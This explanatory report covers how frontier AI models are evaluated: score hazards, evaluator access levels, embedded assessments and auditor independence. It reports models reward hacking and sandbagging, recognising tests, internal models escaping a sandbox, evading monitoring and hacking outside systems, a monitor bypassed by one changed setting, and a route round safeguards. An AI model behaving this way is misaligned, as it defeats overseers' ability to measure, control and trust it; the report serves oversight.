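When testers count refusals as failures, they mistake unwillingness for inability, and the capability score comes out too low. In two of its biology tests, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, yet did better than a newer checkpoint on those they answered. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 32 of the other 40 correctly. Its raw score is 32%, and its score on the questions it answered is 80%. The second figure is a better guide to its ability, though it is too high if the model mainly refuses the hardest questions. Testers can avoid the problem by using a version that seldom refuses. According to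 the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI gave AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation such a version for their hacking tests.

Contamination raises the score, whether the answers were in the training data or the model finds them online during the test. OpenAI recommends using new or private tasks and checking whether the model can recite details of a task before it starts work. Testers can also switch off internet access. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen before, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

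Broken tasks usually lower the score, because nobody can pass an exercise with a missing file or a wrong answer key. If 10 of the 100 hacking exercises are impossible, a model that solves 70 has solved 78% of the possible ones. Other faults raise the score, such as a solution file left where the model can find it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, made models look overconfident, because a model that was sure of a correct answer got no credit for it. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost all the models appeared better at predicting their own failures. Evaluators can find such faults by inspecting the tasks by hand and reading the transcripts of failed attempts.

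Reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task, raises the score. For example, a model might find the hidden tests that will grade its code. OpenAI cites a METR evaluation that first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers identified successes that came from reward hacking. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times, uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the runs for signs of reward hacking, and has several people review what it finds.

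In a newer case, the result depended heavily on how the reviewers scored cheating. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the range around the 71-hour estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a report on such a test that doesn't mention cheating has probably overlooked it.

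Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, lowers a model's score. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where the model understood that a high score might lead its developer to remove an ability or block its release. The model still answered 99.6% correctly, so its answers showed almost no sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised that its alignment was being tested, compared with 0% in a version that gave it no reason to do badly.

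The 99.6% figure is good evidence that the model did not hold back in this test. It is weaker evidence about other tests, because a model may behave well when it suspects a trap. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, includes evidence of sandbagging (deliberately holding back) in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

To check for sandbagging, testers can run the same questions with and without giving the model a reason to fail, compare the scores and read the model's reasoning. The reasoning is an imperfect guide because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The news site Forkast reported that when GPT-5.6 Sol less often mentioned being tested, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware of the test or that its awareness might be less visible.

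How evaluators treat these hazards can change a result considerably. Suppose reviewers check all 100 hacking exercises and find that 6 of the 70 successes were reward hacks, and that 9 of the 30 failures were refusals and another 4 were broken tasks.

| How the tester counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacks are failures, and every exercise counts | 64 of 100 | 64% |
| Same, but without refusals and broken tasks | 64 of 87 | 74% |
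| Same, and without the reward hacks | 64 of 81 | 79% |
| Without refusals and broken tasks, and reward hacks are successes | 70 of 87 | 80% |

If the developer has set a risk tier at 80%, the model falls in it only under the last method. Readers need the counts, not just the "70%", to redo the calculation.

### Strongest capability, comparison and safeguards

The right set-up depends on the claim the test is meant to support. OpenAI distinguishes claims about a model's strongest capability, claims that compare systems, and claims about the strength of safeguards.

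To find the most a model can do, the tester uses the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. A harness that leaves out something useful makes the model look safer than it is. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding tool, because many users will work with it.

Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they adjust the prompts until it does well on 100 exercises and then report its score on the same exercises, because part of the improvement may apply only to those. The International Network therefore suggests using two to five exercises for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the set-up, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Scoring on fewer exercises makes the result less precise. A score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on 100 exercises and about 18 on 25. With a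 very large set of exercises, testers can use a smaller share for adjustment.

A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every system, and either one harness or a fixed set of harnesses. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and changed its testing software, it retested models to keep their results comparable. A common harness may understate what each model can do, so a fair comparison is not necessarily a good estimate of a model's full capability.

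The number of attempts has to match too. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 66.7% with one attempt and 90.5% with five, while GPT-5.4 had 52.4% and 71.4%. Comparing GPT-5.4's five-attempt score with GPT-5.5's one-attempt score would wrongly rank the older model higher. Even the one-attempt scores differ by only 14.3 points, which is less than the margin of error on either score (16 and 19 points).

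A developer that makes a claim about its safeguards has to define the attacker they are meant to stop. If it claims that its filters withstand experts, experts have to test them with the tools and time that real attackers would have. AISI's specialists needed six hours to develop a general method of getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests. A tester who spent an hour on ordinary requests might have reported that the safeguards worked. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. OpenAI also warns that testers can overstate a weakness if they give the attacker an unrealistic budget, which is a fair point, though it also serves the developer's interests.

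Neither OpenAI's guidance nor the International Network's covers propensities, or how a system usually behaves. To assess these in the hiring assistant, the employer should test it with the vendor's normal settings, the recruiters' own instructions and CVs like the ones the employer receives. The employer should also repeat each test, because the Princeton researchers, who ran every task five times, found that the same system often gives different results on the same task.

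### The fields of a usable report

OpenAI's guidance ends with a list of details that a report should include. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, an earlier standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has a longer list of 28 criteria. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The two lists overlap, but each includes details that the other omits.

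| Field | What to state | OpenAI's list | STREAM's checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the test should show, and which threat it concerns | Yes, except the threat | Yes |
| Tasks | Number and type, with an example | In general terms | Yes |
| Model | Exact version and settings | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | Which ones were active | Yes | Yes |
| Harness | Prompts, tools and memory, and why the tester chose them | Yes | Under elicitation |
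| Budget | Tokens, attempts, time and cost | Yes | No separate item |
| Scoring | Who or what graded the answers, and who checked the grading | Only for hazards | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs and margin of error | No | Yes |
| Baseline | How people or other systems do on the same tasks | No | Yes |
| Validity checks | Signs of the five hazards, and their effect on the score | Yes | No separate item |
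| Interpretation | The conclusion, and what result would have changed it | No | Yes |

The last field is there to keep developers from choosing a standard after they see the score. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they decided this before the test. In their example, a score below 60% on a laboratory test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, while a higher score only means that more testing is needed. They also want the report to state how long staff had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

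STREAM grades only the reporting, so a bad test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. The full description is still useful, because readers can see from it that the test is bad.

In January 2026 NIST published a draft on the same subject, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until 31 March. The draft divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It covers more of the process than STREAM and isn't limited to one kind of risk. According to the Princeton comment, its reporting practices include sharing results for individual tasks, releasing transcripts and qualifying claims. The Princeton researchers object that the draft concentrates on how often a system succeeds. They want reports to also show how much results vary between runs and how serious the failures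 are, since returning an answer in the wrong format and deleting a database each count as one failure.

The EU code regulates the quality of tests as well as what developers write about them. According to Apollo Research (2026), Appendix 3.1 requires high scientific and technical rigour, and Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that reduces the risk of a model deceiving its testers. The Future of Life Institute adds that under Appendix 3.2 the elicitation must be at least state of the art and match both the abilities of likely attackers and the expected use of the model. Developers can do this, for example, by changing the computing budget, tools and prompts, or by training the model further. These requirements are demanding, but they leave a developer more freedom than a checklist like STREAM's.

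Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) does not apply to the lighter tests that developers run at trigger points between full assessments. Readers therefore need to know which kind of test produced a score.

Public reports have often left out elicitation altogether. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had published about one recent model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their elicitation methods. OpenAI stated which kinds of test used repeated attempts or tools, but not which ones used its custom training, harnesses or prompts. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported nothing about elicitation. They may have done more than they published, but a reader of their reports can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or the test failed to bring it out.

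### Deciding whether a report applies

Suppose a security firm builds GPT-5.5 into a product that looks for weaknesses in its clients' networks, and wants to know whether a dishonest customer could use the product to carry out an attack. OpenAI's system card describes a test by AISI in which the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The model failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The firm compares the test with its own product, whose details are invented for this example.

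| Field | AISI's test | The firm's product | Does the result carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A version representative of the launch, and one with fewer refusals | The released model, with later updates | Probably, if OpenAI confirms that the updates were minor |
| Task | A 32-step attack, with the attacker already inside and no active defences | Used on small firms with weak security and on banks with security staff | Only for the small firms |
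| Harness | Not described | The firm's own, with extra scanning tools | Unclear |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt, with performance still rising | 200 million tokens | The product may do better |
| Safeguards | AISI could not verify the final configuration | The final configuration, plus identity checks | No |
| Validity checks | No account of a search for reward hacking | – | The firm has to ask |

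To interpret the differences, the firm checks whether its product gives the model more or less help than the test did. If the product offers more tools or tokens, a success in the test still applies to the product, but a failure may not. The reverse is true if the product offers fewer.

If the one success was genuine, the firm should assume that the model can attack a small, poorly defended network once someone has got inside, because the firm's product has twice the budget and additional tools. AISI concluded, more cautiously, that the result "may indicate" such a capability. The firm shouldn't enter 10% as the chance of success in a risk estimate, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

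The model's failure on the industrial control system is less useful to the firm, because the model might have succeeded with more tokens and better tools. The firm therefore can't tell a client that runs a power plant that the product is harmless there. It also can't rely on AISI's safeguard test, and has to test the safeguards in its own product.

The firm can ask OpenAI or AISI for the missing details about the harness and the successful attempt. If it can't get them, it can run a similar exercise with its own product and budget. It will have to go through the table again if it raises the token limit, adds a tool or switches to a newer model.

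## What third-party evaluators can see, and who controls their work

An evaluator can answer the security firm's questions only if the developer let it see the relevant details and allows it to share them. Contracts usually settle both points, and companies seldom publish those contracts. One evaluator may spend a few days prompting a model from its own office, while another works at the developer's headquarters and reads internal logs. The public may hear both described simply as independent evaluations.

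### The model, information about it, and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about the model, and time to test it.

An evaluator with black-box access sends requests and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Black-box access can include more than customers get, such as a version that seldom refuses, copies saved at earlier stages of training, or a switch that turns off the safety filters. AISI's hacking tests on a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 would count as black-box under this definition.

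Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see part of what happens inside the model. The evaluator may read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, or observe some of the network's internal activity. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples the evaluator chooses. With white-box access, the evaluator sees all the internal activity and the gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output, and can retrain the model towards a goal the evaluator sets.

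The non-public information concerns training data, deployment settings, safeguards and the developer's own tests, and a developer can disclose each in more or less detail. For example, it might tell an evaluator only that its own tests do not contradict the evaluator's findings, as OpenAI did for METR. It could also describe the tests' methods, sample sizes and margins of error, or share the full reports and transcripts. If six of the frontier model's 70 solved exercises were reward hacks, an evaluator would probably need the transcripts to discover them.

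Evaluators given one to three weeks can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to build a harness for the new model, write new tests or repeat failed ones. More time makes the results more reliable, but it may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the evaluation, so that the results apply to an outdated version.

More of one part only partly makes up for less of another. Log-probabilities, for instance, save time by giving a precise result from fewer runs. But a team with five days can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports, and even a complete description of the training data may not reveal a fault that shows only in the network's internal activity.

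### How black-box tests miss dangers

A false negative occurs when a test misses a dangerous ability or tendency that a model has. Black-box testing is prone to false negatives because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and their results depend heavily on how well they choose those prompts.

One reason evaluators can miss dangerous behaviour is that it is rare. If a frontier model responds to a certain request with a working attack once in 5,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 1,000 responses has an 82% chance of seeing no attack. Criminals who make 20,000 attempts after the release have a 98% chance of getting at least one. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities could calculate the chance of a particular response without waiting for it to appear. This works best for short answers, since the model could word a long one in many ways.

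Hidden triggers are harder to find. If someone has tampered with the training data so that the model drops its safeguards when it reads a certain three-word phrase, an evaluator working from a vocabulary of 50,000 words would have 125 trillion phrases to try. With access to the model's gradients, the evaluator can search for inputs that make the harmful output more likely, though the search can fail. If the model can do something but refuses or holds back, fine-tuning it on a few examples may reveal the ability.

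Charnock and colleagues cite research in which white-box methods uncovered behaviour that ordinary prompting had missed. That research used open models, which anyone can download. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box testing on a closed model, so how much it would help there was unknown.

Like a low token limit, limited access mainly weakens findings that a model can't do something. Developers and regulators are most likely to cite those findings when they want to show that a release is safe.

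### The levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels to make it easier to state what access an evaluator had. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with written reasoning, versions that seldom refuse, and filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning, log-probabilities, responses of the filters | White-box: all internal activity, gradients, retraining towards any goal, the filters themselves |
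| Information | System prompt, tools, topics included in and excluded from training, statements about internal results | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used when the model runs | Full internal reports and transcripts, contents of the training data, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What the evaluator can conclude | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses | How capable the model may be at its strongest, and how well safeguards withstand a targeted attack | The same with the most confidence, and whether the developer's own reported results are right |
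| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Large jumps where the release depends on the result |

For the frontier model, an AL1 evaluator could report that it did not get the model to complete a network attack. An AL2 evaluator could add that the model still failed after training on similar attacks, which is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. An evaluator would need AL3 access to compare the developer's published score with the transcripts behind it.

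The levels are a useful shorthand, but a developer can give different levels in the three parts, so a report that lists only "AL2" could mislead readers. The paper also describes AL1 inconsistently. It says evaluators at this level lack the time to design their own tests, but AL1 includes 20 business days, which the paper elsewhere treats as enough.

### Appendix 3.4 and actual testing times

Under Appendix 3.4 of the EU code, signatories give evaluation teams access to the model's internals and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate. Where relevant to the risk and the method, they also provide the model's specification, system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough evaluation time for most risks and methods.

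The code ties its key word, "appropriate", to best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own reading, and they acknowledge that the code allows others.

Developers have often fallen short of even the lowest level. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, about a quarter of the time given in the code's example. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any developer had given outsiders more than 20 business days, or more information about training data than AL1 requires. Developers have done better on access to the model. OpenAI had let outsiders fine-tune a model and read log-probabilities as early as 2023, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had given government institutes details of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is clearly within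 developers' reach. This seems right for access to the model, because developers have already provided most of what AL2 requires there, though not necessarily all at once.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that outside testing in 2026 still mostly meant sending prompts to a model through an interface. Some evaluators got more than the public version. METR and SecureBio tested variants of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions. For a report covering February to March, METR also examined the most advanced models that companies were using internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered its detailed questionnaire about capabilities, internal use of AI and monitoring. The questionnaire gave METR information it could not have got by prompting the models, but METR had to rely on the companies to answer truthfully.

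### Evaluators inside the company

A developer's staff use its newest models to write code and run experiments, often before anyone outside has tested them. The danger depends on what the models can reach inside the company and whether anyone notices when they misbehave. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their sandbox (a closed-off test environment), evaded monitoring and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests.

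Embedded assessments are meant to cover such risks. Evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and get roughly the same access as an employee in a similar job. They can test internal systems, interview staff, attend meetings and read records. They can also compare these sources. To check a policy that staff review every alert within an hour, for example, an evaluator can look up the times in the log and ask the people on the night shift.

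METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. One system monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice this. METR also found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day.

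METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the second at OpenAI in July and August, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions about early drafts of the report. They studied records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the program that scored them worked.

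Both assessments were narrow. One person in three weeks could examine only part of Anthropic's monitoring, and METR's report mentions no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a problem. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not prompt the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The weaknesses found at Anthropic are good evidence that evaluators inside a company can discover things that outsiders would miss, but two short visits can't show that the rest of either company's controls work.

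Since then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to giving evaluators ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, because a company's internal models and permissions change too quickly for occasional visits.

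Other industries have precedents for on-site oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps staff on site at the largest banks. The comparison is limited because those inspectors work for the government and the plant can't remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI have made voluntary promises, which they could withdraw or interpret narrowly.

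### Secrets, security and staff time

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators more access. An evaluator with log-probabilities may be able to work out the size and design of the network. With white-box access, someone might reconstruct parts of the model. A fine-tuned version without safeguards could help a criminal if it leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and those working in a developer's office can overhear things unrelated to their work.

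Most proposed remedies come from other industries. The evaluator can work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers, or on site with a company laptop. The developer can limit access to what the task requires, log everything the evaluator opens, and check notes before the evaluator takes them out of the building. Confidentiality agreements reduce the risk further, as do waiting periods before an evaluator may join a competitor. US law already requires certain senior bank examiners to wait one year before working for a bank they supervised.

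Working on site can be safer than working remotely because the developer doesn't have to send passwords or sensitive files over the internet. Technical solutions are less mature. Anthropic and AISI have tried OpenMined's PySyft, software that lets an evaluator and a developer run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. As of January 2026, they had used it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

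Legal risk is harder to remove. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree to warn the developer of such demands and ask the court for confidential treatment. They accept that much of the risk will remain, because an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing would be worthless. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them.

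Assessments also take up the time of a developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff. Standard contracts and a single contact person would save some of it. The time required is a bigger problem for evaluators, because few organisations can do this work, and staff who spend months in one developer's office can't test anyone else's models.

These remedies justify more access than developers usually gave in 2025. White-box access is a security problem, so starting with on-site trials is reasonable. Security is a much weaker reason to refuse an evaluator a fourth week of black-box testing, because the evaluator can already query the model.

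Some of the protections can also be misused. For example, a developer that reviews an evaluator's notes for trade secrets can also look for unfavorable findings.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

In most cases the developer chooses the evaluator and decides when it starts and what it tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's large member developers, states that developers may engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. A developer probably knows best when a test would be informative, but it could also use its control over timing to avoid inconvenient tests.

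Developers sometimes also pay for the evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they test, and proposes a pooled fund for assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the auditors in the Enron scandal earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator specialising in them could hardly stay below those limits.

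Evaluators paid from a pooled fund would still need developers to give them access to the next model, so they would have a reason not to offend developers. This dependence matters less to organisations with other work. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a representative of Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence. This is Redwood's view of itself, but it is plausible for a group that also does research.

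Control over publication may matter even more than payment. METR could publish its report on four companies without their approval, although it removed some supporting context without marking each omission. OpenAI had broader rights over the report on the Hugging Face incident. It could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, and the report includes comments on how significant the redactions were.

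Some proposals include an exit clause that lets a developer stop publication altogether. Charnock and colleagues note that this may persuade more companies to take part, but that it also hides bad results. If ten companies commission assessments, four turn out badly and the companies block three of those, the public sees six good results out of seven, or 86%, when the true share is 60%. Readers could correct for this only if they knew about all ten assessments, so a developer that blocks a report should at least have to disclose that the assessment took place.

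Amodei proposes letting developers redact material that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to others or a security risk, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The rule is sensible but has a large loophole, because a finding that would drive customers away is also commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator to keep editorial control and to state whether any redaction affects its conclusions. This would narrow the loophole, since readers would at least know when something important was missing.

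### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its standard AEF-1, last updated in December 2025. The evaluator must have enough technical access to assess whatever it is testing, and must be free to choose its methods. Its payment must not depend on the result, and it must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. The standard also recommends that the developer share, where relevant, the system prompt, known vulnerabilities, earlier internal results and information about training. If users can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to do so too.

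Evaluators wrote much of this standard for themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists METR staff among its authors. They know from experience which restrictions spoil a test, but they also benefit from rules that give evaluators more access and freedom. AEF-1 does not state how much access is "sufficient" for a particular test. The levels AL1 to AL3 are meant to fill that gap.

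Outsiders also struggle to check whether anyone meets the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects in Africa and of international joint tests, applied AEF-1 to twelve projects. Because the contracts were not public, the researchers had to judge access and independence from what they could observe. An evaluator could solve this by publishing the relevant clauses, as OpenAI has done with excerpts from some of its testing agreements.

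Beyond disclosure, Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a public body that inspects the auditors. They also called for progress by the end of 2026 on payment models in which the audited company does not pay its auditor directly. Strict rules would exclude many qualified people, since a large proportion of experts have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let former employees contribute to an audit in a limited technical role if the auditor discloses it.

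Even a fully independent evaluator can produce a useless report if someone else has defined the task badly. In September 2026, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the US advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that a poorly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An honest, competent auditor who compared only how often the hiring assistant recommends men and women could miss that it invents dismissals.

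### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusions about a company. Charnock and colleagues' access levels, by contrast, describe only what an evaluator gets for a test. Several people behind the AAL proposal work for organisations that stand to gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and UL Solutions, a company that sells testing and certification.

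| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor can detect | What it can still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Already |
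| AAL-2 | At least several months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, safety cases, interviews across departments | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Perhaps early 2027 |
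| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues call these figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-4 is meant for extreme cases, such as checking whether two rival countries are complying with an agreement on AI.

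The levels cover the whole company because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. A developer may have a well-protected public model and a riskier internal one with access to more tools. Brundage and colleagues call this problem portfolio blindness, and OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which involved internal models, illustrates it. A finding can also become outdated, for instance when the developer adds a tool, and the auditor should then withdraw the finding.

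The labels in the two schemes don't match exactly. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores used to compute log-probabilities, in AAL-1, which is mostly black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. A list of what the evaluator received is therefore more useful to readers than the name of the access level. The embedded assessments of 2026 fit neither scheme well. They gave evaluators a much closer view of internal systems than AAL-1 requires, but were far too short and narrow for AAL-2.

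Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and some companies did not name the evaluators they used. METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk that its model might commit sabotage was one of the first audits to reach AAL-1. More such audits may follow, partly because of laws such as Illinois's SB 315, which requires an annual independent audit of large developers.

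An AAL-1 auditor of the frontier model might conclude that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Auditors at this level accept most of what the developer tells them without checking it. If the developer also had a version with better tools and didn't mention it, the conclusion would not cover that version, and the auditor would have no way of knowing.

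## Which parts of a developer's assessment a third-party report can supply

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a third-party evaluator can confirm the developer's own work, test the same claims by different methods, or contribute expertise that the developer lacks.

In the earlier example, the frontier model solved 70 of 100 hacking exercises and the threshold for the risk tier was 80. An evaluator could confirm the score by repeating the exercises with the same prompts and scoring, if it has a nearly identical model and full instructions. More often, evaluators repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They can also review the test design or check whether the developer's safety case follows from its evidence. A reviewer who only reads documents may spot a bad argument but will miss a bug that appeared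 when the tests ran.

An evaluator using different methods might skip the exercises and have the model attack a simulated company network. If the model fails there too, the two results are stronger evidence than two runs of the same exercises, because two different methods are less likely to share a flaw. The forum also puts attempts to break a model's safeguards in this category. It warns that outside methods vary in quality, and that few people have both the skill to draw out a model's abilities and deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

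Experts who supplement the developer's work are effectively part of its team. If a professional hacker designs harder exercises that the developer then runs and interprets, the result is part of the developer's own assessment, and the developer shouldn't present it as independent confirmation.

The forum argues that outside assessments complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them, because internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply. The forum represents large developers, which have an interest in keeping control of their assessments. Its argument is a good reason for developers to keep testing, but a weaker reason for anyone else to rely on the scores they publish.

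UK AISI, which does not sell models, took a similar view in October 2024. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes independent tests as a complement to internal ones and the science as too young for an evaluator to certify a system as safe. AISI also asks developers for their internal results, which it uses for calibration, and for regular discussions with the staff who know the model best, so its own tests would probably get worse if developers stopped testing.

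### The case for outside measurement

The most obvious reason to take measurement away from developers is their conflict of interest. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its new model may have to delay the product or pay for stronger safeguards. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-assessment in other industries. They add that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result.

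Even honest developers report scores that can't be compared directly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that many companies have used to advertise their models. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them with a planning tool, then tested Claude 4 on all 500 without it. The company averaged five trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used only 477 of the tasks. A model that solves 400 of those 477 scores 84%, but depending on the other 23, it could score from 80% to 85% on all 500, a range wide enough to reverse the order of two leading models.

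An outside evaluator can run the same test on rival models, including those that competitors cannot easily obtain. AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview the same 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. One extra success in ten is too small a difference to rank the models, but the test conditions were similar. OpenAI's system card had given GPT-5.5's result in AISI's test as one success in ten, so an evaluator's findings are worth checking at the source.

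Some evaluators also know things that developers don't. AISI points out that a detailed model of a risk often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which a state body can obtain more easily than a company. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this argument and considers outside help particularly useful in specialised or classified areas.

Advocates of outside measurement want each AI company to submit a nearly final model to an independent organisation at least a week before release. The organisation would run the standard benchmarks in the same way for every company and, on request, run them again with the company's preferred harness. It would publish both scores at launch. Several funders would share the cost, and AI companies would have no seats on the organisation's board. The proposal is based on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new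 cars since 1997. Carmakers complained at first that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later.

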